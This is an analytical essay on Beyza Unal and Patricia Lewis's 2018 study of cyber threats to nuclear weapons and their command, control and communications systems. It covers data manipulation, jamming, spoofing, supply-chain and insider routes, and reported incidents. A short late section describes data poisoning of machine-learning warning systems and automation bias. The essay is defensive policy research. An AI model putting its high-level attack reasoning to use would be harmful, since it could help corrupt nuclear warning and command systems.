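# Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis on the Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons and Their Command Systems

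## The 2018 report and the command systems it examines

In January 2018 Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis, researchers at the London policy institute Chatham House, published *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a study of what computer attacks could do to nuclear arsenals. They argued that a state could launch nuclear weapons by mistake because its leaders had unknowingly relied on false information. An attacker could cause such a launch by altering, blocking or inventing part of the information that reaches the people able to fire the weapons, even if the attacker could not fire them directly.

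Unal and Lewis argue that engineers designed the first nuclear command systems when computing was new and gave little thought to malicious interference. Governments have since added digital parts, each of which may give attackers another way in. A state may not notice an intrusion, so even in peacetime it cannot be certain that its weapons and warnings work as it believes. Unal and Lewis do not present computers as the main nuclear danger, and they accept that human error and faulty equipment have a long history in nuclear forces.

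The report covers the whole nuclear weapons system: the warhead, the missile, aircraft or submarine that carries it, the factories and laboratories that build and maintain them, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold a nuclear launch. The report's central claim is mostly about NC3, and judging it requires knowing roughly how a warning travels through the system and leads to an order.

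### The authors and the origin of the report

In 2018 Lewis was research director of Chatham House's International Security Department, and Unal was a research fellow there. Lewis had earlier directed UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. Unal had worked in a strategic analysis branch at NATO and was studying the cybersecurity of civil nuclear power plants alongside weapons policy. Both have since held other posts. An undated Secure World Foundation profile, *Dr. Beyza Unal*, lists her as deputy director of Chatham House's International Security Programme. A November 2025 article by Lewis and Mian, *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, lists Lewis as an independent consultant in Cork, Ireland. She and Mian co-chair the advisory group.

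The report grew out of a chapter that Unal and Lewis wrote for UNIDIR's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), and it keeps the chapter's list of 13 areas open to attack. Lewis also brought in two earlier Chatham House studies, one from 2014 on occasions when states came close to using nuclear weapons and one from 2016 on the cybersecurity of satellites. Unal and Lewis also drew on the findings of a July 2017 Chatham House meeting of nuclear, cyber and artificial intelligence specialists, for which Heather Roff and Austin Long prepared papers. The Stanley Foundation, an American organisation, supported the project as a partner, and colleagues at UNIDIR commented on the paper.

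A catalogue record lists Unal and Lewis's report under a Chatham House project called Cyber and Nuclear Security, whose stated aim was to assess the civil nuclear sector. The report keeps some of that civil background, for instance in its use of the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges. Chatham House takes no positions of its own, so the conclusions are Unal and Lewis's.

### From warning to order in the United States

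Unal and Lewis explain NC3 mainly through the American example. Much of the detail here comes from a later paper that Unal co-wrote, *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020). According to that paper, American NC3 has up to 160 separate systems, including satellites, radio receivers, aircraft, land stations and control centres. The United States acquired much of this equipment during the Cold War and is now modernising it.

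The first sign of a missile attack would normally come from satellites. Those of the Defense Support Program sit in geosynchronous orbit, keeping pace with the Earth's rotation, and use infrared sensors to detect the heat of a launch. A newer set, the Space Based Infrared System, became operational in 2011 and can scan a wide region while also watching one area closely. On the ground, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System has radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Intelligence centres, weather support centres and a missile warning centre also contribute to the assessment. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the technology that detects and tracks possible launches as semi-automated.

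Before leaders consider a nuclear response, at least two independent kinds of source, such as satellite and radar, must confirm the event. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat, while radar detects radio waves reflected off an object in flight, so a natural disturbance or fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. This protection depends on the two readings being independent, and Unal and Lewis warn that it can fail if someone deliberately interferes with communications. They cite a 1983 *New York Times* article for the rule.

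If both kinds of source indicate an attack, officials hold a missile threat conference with senior leaders, the secretary of defense and US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces. Unal and Lewis note that time would be short but give no figure for how long the conference could last. Its members would rely on data that others had collected and processed to judge events thousands of miles away, and they would have few ways to check the data themselves.

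The decision then falls to the president. Unal and Lewis describe a National Command Authority made up of the president and the secretary of defense, in which the president makes the final decision. Afina and colleagues say more bluntly that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and that others may advise and help to plan but have no veto.

The order goes out as an emergency action message, which directs nuclear crews to carry out a release option. A Permissive Action Link is a code system that keeps a weapon locked until someone supplies the valid code, and it also lets the authorities change codes and manage the weapons. Both are ways to make sure that an order is genuine, not that the warning behind it was true. A president who acted on a false alarm would still send a valid message with valid codes, and the crews would have every reason to obey. The central claim therefore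 does not require an attacker to break the codes.

How the message reaches the forces depends on where they are. Crews in missile silos and aircraft can receive it over two groups of military satellites, whose frequencies are hard to jam and less affected by the atmospheric disturbance from a nuclear explosion. Fixed land lines are also available. Unal and Lewis regard land lines and satellites as fairly robust in peacetime but think the satellites may be more exposed in a conflict. They add that the United States has only a few mobile systems to fall back on. One is the E-6B, an aircraft that lets commanders communicate with silos, bombers and submarines. It can trail a five-mile antenna to reach submerged submarines.

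Submerged submarines are the hardest to reach because satellite frequencies do not penetrate deep water. Large antennas on land instead send them one-way messages by very low frequency radio. To reply, a submarine has to surface or put up an antenna in shallow water, either of which could give away its position. According to Unal and Lewis, the US Navy requires a submarine that receives an order at an unexpected time to surface and validate it, though they cite no source for this. If they are right, this is one of the few points in the chain where the people receiving an order check back before acting on it.

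The 2018 report also contains a factual slip about submarine radio. Unal and Lewis write that the United States uses extremely low frequency radio to communicate with submerged submarines. Afina and colleagues, including Unal, say that this ended in 2004, reportedly in part because the system sent data so slowly. The navy now uses very low frequency radio, which does not reach as deep. The slip does not affect the argument, since submarines still depend on a one-way broadcast, but the passage relies on a web page from 2004, and other parts of the report's account of American NC3 rely on material at least as old.

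### Britain and France

The American sequence leaves leaders very little time. Britain, by contrast, keeps nuclear weapons only at sea, and the Vanguard-class submarine that is always on patrol, sometimes with others, is normally at several days' notice to fire. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch. The order would probably go from a targeting centre in a complex under Whitehall to a transmitting station at Skelton, which would send it by very low frequency radio. A NATO broadcast system is an alternative route.

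Several days is long enough to discover that a warning was false, and Afina and colleagues accept that in theory the delay would prevent an accidental launch. But they point out that the government's 2006 policy paper on the deterrent used the word "normally", which leaves room for shorter notice in abnormal circumstances. A 2013 government review described a deterrent that could strike at short notice during a crisis, although it was explicitly not a statement of policy. So the delay offers most protection in quiet times, because in a crisis, when false information would be most dangerous, a prime minister might already have shortened it.

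Britain also has a plan in case its government is destroyed. Each of the four submarine commanders holds an identical handwritten letter from the prime minister, the "letter of last resort", with instructions to follow. Nobody can alter a handwritten letter through a computer network, but a commander would first have to conclude that the government had ceased to function, presumably from the messages that did or did not arrive. Officials keep the details vague, and Afina and colleagues caution that their sources on the letters are historical.

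In France, only the president can order a launch. The order goes to the chief of the defence staff, who must verify it, lay out a plan and execute it. It travels over a hardened network called RAMSES. If that network fails, a last-resort system transmits from antennas held by balloons above mobile vehicles. France also differs from the United States in early warning. It had run a trial programme with two small infrared satellites but did not expect to have a working satellite warning system by 2020. Unal and Lewis present dual phenomenology as a condition for any nuclear response, but a state without its own warning satellites could meet that condition in the American form only with an ally's data.

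### Sources and scope

The 2018 report draws only on open sources and discussion among invited specialists, and most of its material on command systems concerns the United States. Unal and Lewis acknowledge the focus on the United States in a note, attribute it to the availability of information, and suggest a further study of all nine nuclear-armed states. The report contains little on Russia's command system beyond a paragraph about Perimeter, a Soviet backup system that observers believed could respond to an attack automatically. A retired colonel of the Russian missile forces maintained that a crew still had to carry out the launch order, and Unal and Lewis leave open how much automation Russia uses today. They do not describe how the Chinese, Indian, Pakistani or Israeli systems work.

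Other researchers met the same limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, convened former officials, military leaders and technical experts in 2016 and 2017 to examine four scenarios of cyber threats to nuclear weapons. It too confined its first phase to American systems. Afina and colleagues, writing two years after the Chatham House report, found that most of the public information on NATO's nuclear planning still dated from the Cold War. Some of the information they used had no official confirmation, and they warned that former officials may censor themselves. They tried to compensate with what experts and officials had told them at off-the-record events. Unal and Lewis had their July 2017 meeting but did no systematic interviews, which they recommend to later researchers as a way to learn how far officials trust their own systems.

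Unal and Lewis also chose not to rank the possible attacks, reasoning that any one of them could compromise an entire system if it succeeded. The report is therefore much more useful as a survey of possible weak points than as a guide for a government deciding what to repair first.

It is doubtful how far the American case represents the others. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, summarised a workshop of fifty specialists at Stanford University in January 2019. They found that national NC3 systems differ in technology and in political and military culture, and that they have no common standard of performance. The United States has to replace a vast array of decades-old equipment, whereas China is building current technology into a much simpler network. By the workshop's count, fourteen states have NC3 systems and nine have nuclear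 weapons. Hayes and colleagues concluded that secrecy keeps claims in the field "necessarily modest" because most researchers work outside the systems they study.

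## How false or corrupted data could mislead a launch decision

Unal and Lewis name 13 areas in which an attacker could interfere with a nuclear weapons system. Twelve of them each serve one of four functions, and the other, robotic and autonomous systems, could serve any of the four.

| Function | Exposed areas | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and intelligence | Centres that collect and interpret intelligence | Leaders misjudge whether an attack is under way |
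| Orders | Links between command centres; links from command stations to missiles and the platforms that carry them; links between allied command centres | An order fails to arrive, or a false one does |
| Targeting and navigation | Target data that crews load before launch; live target data from satellites, including position and time signals; live target data from ground stations; weather data; the positions of submarines and other launch platforms; telemetry, the measurements that missiles send to ground and space stations | A weapon goes to the wrong place |
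| Production and transport | Laboratories and assembly plants; transport | A weapon does not work as its owners believe |
| Any of these | Robotic and autonomous systems | Depends on the task |

Six of the 13 areas concern targeting and navigation, and only one concerns warning. Early-warning satellites and radars have no entry of their own, although a mistaken launch would most likely begin with them. Unal and Lewis discuss them separately in a passage on the American warning network, arguing that tampering with its key points would at least destroy confidence in dual phenomenology. The number of areas devoted to a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the risk of a mistaken launch. For example, false weather data could make a missile less accurate but seems unlikely to lead a president to fire one.

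### Altered, blocked and invented data

Unal and Lewis describe three kinds of attack on data: manipulation, jamming and spoofing. The attacks differ in what the operator sees, and therefore in how likely anyone is to notice them.

Data manipulation means altering genuine information that a weapons system or its operators receive, so that a wrong reading looks ordinary. Unal and Lewis think that if an attacker changed the target information before launch, the change could stay hidden until the point of launch. The missile would then go to the wrong place even if the leaders' decision to fire was sound. Altered surveillance data would damage the decision itself, because the real threat would be smaller, larger or somewhere other than leaders believed.

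Unal (2019), in *Cybersecurity of NATO’s Space-based Strategic Assets*, points out that altered data can be much harder to spot than missing data. She worries most about the points where military and civilian networks exchange data, because each operator sees only its own network.

In June 2016 the British submarine HMS Vengeance fired an unarmed Trident missile off Florida, and it reportedly went several thousand miles off course. According to Afina and colleagues, the problem seems to have involved telemetry data, not the missile or the launch system. There was no tampering, so the test is not evidence of whether an attacker could cause such a failure on purpose.

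Jamming blocks a communication channel. The operator sees at once that the link is dead but may not know why. The main danger is to orders, and Unal warns that a president or prime minister might be unable to send them down the chain of command. Leaders would also have to guess what the loss of contact meant.

Early on Saturday 23 October 2010, a launch control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles. That was a ninth of America's land-based intercontinental missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* (2010). Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* that the break lasted nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman told her that a control centre had tried to communicate in the wrong time slot, which produced "unverifiable info". Security forces then spent several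 hours inspecting all 50 launch sites and found no sign of malicious interference.

The cause was a hardware fault. A Defense Department spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that a computer component had probably failed, and later accounts identify it as a circuit card. Afina and colleagues cite reports that routine vibration and heat had dislodged the card. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that someone had installed it improperly. *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), Blair's *New York Times* article as reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, adds that officials at first thought hackers might have breached the firewalls.

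The failure did not bring anyone close to a launch decision. The Air Force said that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, and an airborne control centre could have taken over. But a fault and an attack can look the same at first, and it took hours to check the sites. The White House received its briefing on the Tuesday, three days later. Afina and colleagues argue that in a tense period a similar failure could escalate quickly unless officials had clear procedures for identifying the cause. That seems right, though in 2010 officials responded calmly during a week with no crisis.

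In response to the incident, President Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. Blair reports that investigators found internet connections at Minuteman silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. Unal and Lewis attribute this finding to a report by the Obama administration, but they cite Blair's article, which relies on officials involved in the investigation.

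Spoofing creates false information that appears to come from a legitimate source. A false warning could push leaders towards retaliation, and a false order could reach a crew. Unal and Lewis regard spoofing as potentially the most damaging of the three because it could "hijack decision-making". Militaries used spoofing long before they had digital networks. In the early 1960s, the United States fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators. Unal and Lewis also mention Russian work on a device that can imitate jets, rockets or a missile attack.

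Unal explains that an attacker could send false GPS data without either the transmitter or the receiver noticing, and so disorient troops or even control where they go. Many military communications also use GPS for timing, so interference with GPS could also affect the links that carry orders. Europe's Galileo system has an encrypted service with protection against jamming and spoofing, but when Unal wrote there was no agreement for it to take over if GPS failed.

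The incidents Unal describes are milder than the danger she has in mind. Norwegian and NATO officials said that Russia persistently jammed civilian GPS signals during a large NATO exercise in 2018, and civilian air navigation in Finland was also disrupted. Unal acknowledges that this was electronic interference with radio signals, not a cyberattack. False navigation data would also be more likely to spoil a nuclear missile's aim than to cause a launch.

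False warning data are more serious. Unal argues that false radar information could cause a missile defence system to miss an incoming missile or to fire when it should not. In March 2018 Israel's Iron Dome launched interceptors after mistaking machine-gun fire from Gaza for a threat. The automated system reacted to an attack that was not happening, although no hacker was involved and the weapons were defensive.

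### When two sensors fail together

A second kind of sensor is supposed to catch such errors, and in at least one case it did. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed what looked like an all-out Soviet missile attack. Someone had put a training tape into a computer by mistake, as the writer Eric Schlosser recounts in WFDD's radio interview *Nuclear Command and Control*. Staff investigated quickly and found that other radars, which the tape had not affected, showed no attack. Schlosser says a president might have as little as 10 or 12 minutes to decide on a response.

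Comparing satellite and radar reports helps protect against false data, but an attacker might be able to defeat this check by altering both reports on their way to the people who compare them. The attacker would not need to deceive either sensor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the satellites have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, and the radars have the same chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both raise a false alarm on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an intruder feeds both systems false data showing an attack. That is 100 times more likely than the coincidence, so the intruder would cause nearly all the false alarms that passed the two-sensor test.

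Better sensors would hardly help. If engineers made each one ten times more reliable, the chance of a coincidence would fall to one in 100 million, but the intruder's chance would stay at one in 10,000. Keeping the channels separate would help a great deal, because an intruder who could reach only the satellite data would still need the radars to go wrong on the same day, and the chance of that is one in 10 million.

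Nobody knows the real probabilities. Unal calls estimates of the probability of a cyberattack "unreliable at best", which is why she and Lewis prefer to describe threats, weaknesses and consequences in words. The example shows only that a small chance of a shared failure can matter more than a very low rate of separate failures.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, assesses the likelihood of a shared failure more precisely than Unal and Lewis do. She argues that modern warning networks have so many sensors that an attack on one would achieve little, because computers can compare the readings and discard those that do not fit. But the data increasingly flow into a few large centres for processing, and an attacker who corrupted the data or the algorithms there could distort the whole picture. Even small changes might lead operators to distrust everything they received.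 Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind for escalation. She reasons from the structure of networks, however, and has no evidence of such an attack on a nuclear power.

It would also be very difficult to carry out. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated", though he thinks attempts could still cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. His point about access is a reason to make the 1 in 10,000 probability assigned to the intruder in the worked example much smaller. That probability would have to fall below one in a million before coincidence became the greater danger.

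### Attacks on systems with two uses

The centres and satellites that handle nuclear warnings often also serve conventional forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. A country could therefore damage its opponent's nuclear warning system while trying only to win a conventional war.

In his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton argued that both sides in a war between the United States and either Russia or China could have strong incentives to attack dual-use systems. Afina and colleagues describe two ways he thinks this could lead to escalation. The victim could misread an attack on its satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike. It could also fear that it is about to lose a military option, such as the ability to destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons, and act before that happens.

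Afina and colleagues accept that the risk exists but object to how Acton argues for it. They say that his cases are hypothetical and put states in an escalatory posture from the start. "Escalation is a choice," they write, and a government that loses a satellite can choose to wait. They add that a state's survival does not always depend on its nuclear forces surviving, and that conventional and cyber operations might sometimes help calm a crisis.

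This usefully corrects any suggestion that one event must lead to the next. But it does not refute Acton's point about misread warnings, because leaders choose according to what they believe is happening. A president who wrongly believed that a nuclear strike was coming would also be making a choice. Unal herself had made a very similar argument with Lewis two years earlier.

Schneider's work suggests that the design of the network matters as much as entanglement, the sharing of systems between conventional and nuclear forces. A few large shared centres would be tempting targets in a conventional war, and losing one could be disastrous. With many small shared sensors, losing a few matters much less, and sharing may even make the warning system more robust. But such a network is more complex, which she thinks makes accidents more likely.

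### Hidden access and doubt

An attack can cause trouble even if it never takes effect. Unal and Lewis describe malicious software that an attacker plants in peacetime and sets to stay inactive until a certain condition is met, such as a launch order arriving. The victim might find it after days or years, or never.

In a crisis, officials who suspect that such software is present could interpret everything else differently. Afina and colleagues note that whether a state treats an incident as a glitch or a surprise attack depends on how much it trusts its deterrent and how well it can investigate. They also argue that nuclear forces lose some of their deterrent value once their owner suspects that an opponent has penetrated their command systems.

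The opposite problem is misplaced confidence, which Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explored in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a 2017 article that Unal and Lewis cite. A state can usually make a threat more credible by showing its strength, such as by moving troops to a border. But it cannot reveal that it has hacked an opponent's missiles, because the opponent would then find the flaw and repair it. So the attacker believes the missiles will not work, the victim believes they will, and both may refuse to back down. Unal and Lewis similarly warn that both sides could become overconfident and take greater risks.

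It is not obvious what leaders would do in either situation. A government that doubted its weapons might become more cautious, or it might hurry to use them while it still could.

### Wargames with hacked command systems

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) investigated this question in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other places in several countries. Seventy-one per cent of the players were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

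Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario without playing against each other, and the players then answered a survey.

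The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some teams had a secret way to hack and disable the neighbour's NC3, some learned that the neighbour had such a hack against theirs, some were in both situations, and some were in neither. The hack was very likely to work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
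|---|---|---|
| A hack, but no weakness | 41% | 21% |
| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness, but no hack | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9 per cent did in the second, and all of them had a hack of their own. Knowing about a weakness did not drive players to strike early. Among teams with a weakness and no hack, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that knowing about the weakness encouraged nuclear restraint.

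Having a hack made players bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only a hack used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a hack still planned a cyberattack on the neighbour's NC3. Forty-three teams in this scenario described a campaign to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on the hack, often alongside air strikes or other conventional attacks. These results fit Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about overconfidence much better than the idea that fear leads directly to a first strike.

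Some teams responded to weaknesses in their NC3 by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Such measures protect a state's ability to retaliate, but they also make an accidental launch more likely.

The percentages are limited evidence. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so the 21 per cent that used nuclear weapons may represent only about six teams. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hack more powerful than any likely to exist, and players in a three-hour game know that nobody will die.

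The game has a more important limit as evidence for Unal and Lewis's central claim. The hack prevented a launch but did not produce false warnings, and players never had to decide whether an apparent attack was real. The results are therefore some evidence of how people behave when they doubt their weapons, but very little evidence of how they would behave if someone had corrupted their information.

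### AI in warning and decisions

The teams that automated their launch systems removed human judgement from the decision. Unal and Lewis worry more about a subtler problem, automation bias, in which people believe what a machine reports without questioning it. They think that heavy reliance on autonomous systems would encourage this, and that one machine might likewise accept false data from another. Close monitoring could reduce the risk, but only if the people and algorithms doing it treated the data as possibly false. They point to past near misses in which human judgement helped prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a disaster.

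Afina and colleagues add the risk of data poisoning. A machine-learning system learns from examples, and an attacker who corrupts those examples can make it draw the wrong conclusions later. Unlike manipulating live data, this can cause errors even when the sensors work properly and their readings arrive intact, because the system misinterprets the readings. A second sensor would be little help if the same system interpreted both readings.

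Unal also thinks machine learning could help defend networks by detecting unusual activity, though she notes that an attacker might compromise the learning process there too. Another difficulty is that military systems have little data to learn from. No country has records of a large nuclear missile attack, so a system that had to recognise one would depend heavily on simulations.

In 2020 Afina and colleagues wrote that AI played no part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, although armed forces were slowly adopting it for other decisions. By 2026 Schneider was describing data centres that use machine learning to analyse information from both conventional and nuclear warning sensors. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That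 promise rules out an automatic launch but offers less protection against automation bias, because the person in the loop may have only minutes to question the system's output.

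## How attackers could get in through suppliers, maintenance and insiders

An attacker who wants to corrupt warning data or a launch order first needs a route, or attack vector, into a system that handles it. The most sensitive military networks have few or no outside connections, so Unal and Lewis look beyond the internet to the companies that make the equipment, the crews that service it and the people allowed to use it.

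### Suppliers, repairs and staff

Supply-chain risk is the danger that someone compromises hardware or software before delivery, or during an update or repair. Computer chips are an obvious worry because most countries buy them on the world market rather than making them in government laboratories. According to Unal and Lewis, a tampered chip could leak data while seeming to work normally, corrupt the data it handles, or stop working. The owner would probably notice if a chip stopped working, but might go years without noticing that one was leaking or corrupting data.

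Software companies often keep a backdoor, a private way into their products, so that they can repair faults later. An attacker who discovers it can use it too. Military contracts also specify parts and programs long in advance, so some may be obsolete or already compromised by the time the equipment enters service.

Private companies do much of the work on nuclear weapons in the United States and Britain, and hackers attack them constantly. Unal and Lewis list several breaches at General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman in 2010 and a large attack on Lockheed Martin in 2011. In 2016 an American court sentenced a Chinese businessman to prison for helping hackers steal military information from Boeing. The public record is probably incomplete, because companies that disclose attacks risk lawsuits and a fall in their share price. The known cases mostly involve stolen information. Thieves may learn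 from a stolen design where a system is weak, but they still have to find a way to interfere with it.

Maintenance matters most for submarines. A submerged submarine has an air gap, meaning its computers are physically separate from the internet and other outside networks. In port, however, crews and contractors connect digital equipment to repair or test its systems, and that equipment could introduce malicious software. This is a particular concern for Britain, which relies entirely on submarines to carry its nuclear weapons.

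Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access causes a breach, on purpose or by mistake. Unal (2018) points out in *Cyber Armageddon* that a malicious employee could plant harmful software at a weapons complex. Carelessness is probably more common. Afina and colleagues recall that in 2008 a USB drive infected US Central Command's computers with a malicious program called agent.btz. The next year, a virus reportedly spread through the French navy's internal network because someone had not installed Microsoft's updates. The French defence ministry denied claims that the virus had also affected aircraft.

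Outsiders can also exploit honest employees to get in. In December 2018 American prosecutors accused two members of a Chinese hacking group, APT10, of stealing data that included the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Afina and colleagues argue that hackers could use such details to deceive sailors, or to impersonate them and enter command systems with their credentials. They do not say that APT10 did this.

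### Air gaps and Stuxnet

Unal and Lewis think governments should stop relying on air gaps. Their main example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but Unal and Lewis say the program got in on a thumb drive. It made the centrifuges run at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet is therefore also a real case of false data misleading nuclear operators, though the target was a fuel plant and not a weapon.

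Unal and Lewis also cite a 2014 experiment in which researchers used radio signals to link an isolated network to a nearby mobile phone, and a 2016 one in which a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel extracted data from an isolated computer through the noise of its cooling fans. These experiments are weaker evidence for the danger Unal and Lewis have in mind, because both methods get data out of a computer that already has malicious software on it, while an attacker who wanted to falsify a warning would have to get data in.

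Afina and colleagues also note that a network designed to be separate rarely stays so throughout its life, because people patch it, service it, add digital parts and bring smart devices near it. This is a better reason to distrust air gaps than the experiments with radio signals and fans. Air gaps may still be useful, however. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, two states with exceptional resources, and an air gap may keep out almost everyone else.

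### The incidents in the 2018 report

Stuxnet is well documented. The evidence for the other incidents in the 2018 report varies widely in strength, and none of it shows that an attacker reached a nuclear warhead.

The most dramatic example is the claim that the United States infiltrated North Korea's missile systems and caused test failures. Unal and Lewis say only that it "is reported to have" done so, citing newspaper articles, with no official confirmation. New missiles often fail for ordinary reasons, so a series of failures does not show sabotage. There is better evidence that North Korea was exposed to such an attack. Investigators who examined debris from an Unha-3 rocket launched in 2012 found that most of the recovered components came from Britain, the United States and South Korea, and that United Nations sanctions did not restrict them. Unal and Lewis conclude that the programme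 was open to infiltration through its suppliers. That seems fair, but foreign parts show only that there was an opportunity. The tests involved missiles and rockets, not nuclear warheads.

The Minuteman case involves nuclear weapons more directly, but Unal and Lewis overstate their source. They write that the silos "are believed to be particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks" and cite Bruce Blair's 2017 article, which Gulf News reprinted as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. Blair described a flaw in the silos' internet connections that went unnoticed for years but was repaired after investigators found it. The flaw could have disabled the missiles but not launched them, and he gave no evidence that anyone had exploited it. He still had doubts about the underground cables and backup radio antennas used to launch the missiles.

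The same article describes a more alarming case that Unal and Lewis leave out. According to Blair, the Pentagon discovered a firewall breach in the mid-1990s that could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which the navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. In response, the navy changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected order unless a second source confirmed it. This is probably the origin of the safeguard that Unal and Lewis describe without a citation, although they say the submarine has to surface and Blair mentions only the second source. If he was right, outsiders might have been able to send a false launch order, which is much closer to Unal and Lewis's central claim than disabled missiles are. He relied on interviews with unnamed military officials.

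The claim about Patriot missiles is the weakest. Unal and Lewis write that German-owned Patriot missiles in Turkey "were reported to have been hacked in 2015". The Patriot is an air-defence system, and these batteries had no nuclear role. The story came from a German trade newspaper, Behörden Spiegel, which said that the system had carried out "mysterious" commands in late 2014 or early 2015. In *Has Germany's Patriot missile system been hacked?*, Abbany (2015) reports that a German Defence Ministry spokesman told him the ministry had looked into the matter "intensively" and found no evidence. The newspaper's editor told him that the source was still active in the armed forces sector, but that the allegation took up only four or five lines of a longer investigation.

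Sandro Gaycken, a computer security expert who had advised the German government, told Abbany he had heard that the incident did not happen. But he did not think the idea far-fetched, since military systems use much the same commercial technology as companies. In *Alleged hacking of Patriot missiles (2014-2015)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, Van Benthem and Lahmann list the suspected attacker and the purpose as unknown and quote the ministry's description of the reports as "baseless". Unal and Lewis do not mention the denial, although it was public by July 2015. The evidence that the Patriot has weaknesses is stronger. Afina and colleagues note that in 2018 the Pentagon's testing office reported cybersecurity shortfalls in an upgrade to the US Army's version.

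The last case concerns old software on British ships. In June 2017 newspapers reported that the control room of the new aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth had a version of Windows XP, a system first released in 2001. Weeks earlier, the WannaCry ransomware had locked computers around the world, and critics asked why the navy would allow such software on its carriers and Trident submarines. The Ministry of Defence answered that the systems were up to date and that the new carriers would not use Windows XP in operation. Unal and Lewis report this reply and note that WannaCry hit Windows 7 much harder than XP. Nobody claimed that an attacker had entered the ships' computers. As Unal and Lewis describe the reply, its assurance about Windows XP did not cover the submarines, which, unlike the carriers, have nuclear weapons.

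Unal and Lewis also wrongly say that WikiLeaks revealed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret 2012 order that told American agencies to prepare for defensive and offensive cyber operations. The Guardian published it in June 2013, and its source was Edward Snowden, who had worked for a National Security Agency contractor. The mistake does not affect their point that the United States was willing to carry out such attacks, and the leak supports their argument about insiders, because Snowden had authorised access when he took the document. But the passages they quote do not mention nuclear weapons, so their statement that "it must be assumed" that some states direct such operations at nuclear systems is reasonable but only a guess.

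### What official inspectors found

The 2020 paper has firmer evidence, because much of it comes from official inspectors who could examine the systems. In 2017 the Pentagon's Inspector General audited seven contractors of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops America's defences against ballistic missiles, and published the findings in March 2018. Afina and colleagues summarise them. The contractors did not consistently require a second proof of identity besides a password, and some passwords were weak. Three of the seven had failed to identify and fix vulnerabilities on classified networks that held technical information about missile defence. The auditors also found poorly protected removable drives, sensitive but unclassified information on personal devices, and failures to keep or review activity records properly. Without those records, a company might be unable to tell afterwards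 whether someone had broken in.

A second report, in December 2018, found similar failings at the Pentagon's own facilities. Officials had known about one vulnerability since 1990 and had not fixed it. Some facilities did not encrypt removable drives, and some classified networks had no way to detect intruders. The Inspector General warned that an adversary who obtained technical details of the missile defences might be able to get around them.

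These audits found that basic precautions were missing where one would expect them, but they do not show that anyone exploited the gaps. They also concern missile defence, which is separate from the weapons themselves, although Afina and colleagues treat the contractors as handling sensitive parts of NC3. Missile defence is most closely connected to NC3 where it shares sensors with nuclear warning.

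In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a wider review of American weapons. It concluded that the Defense Department was only beginning to understand how to protect them, after years of concentrating on the security of its networks and neglecting the weapons connected to them. Pavel Karasev, a researcher at Moscow State University, points out that Afina and colleagues left out the review's most striking finding, that testers had discovered "mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in virtually all the major weapons programmes they tested between 2012 and 2017.

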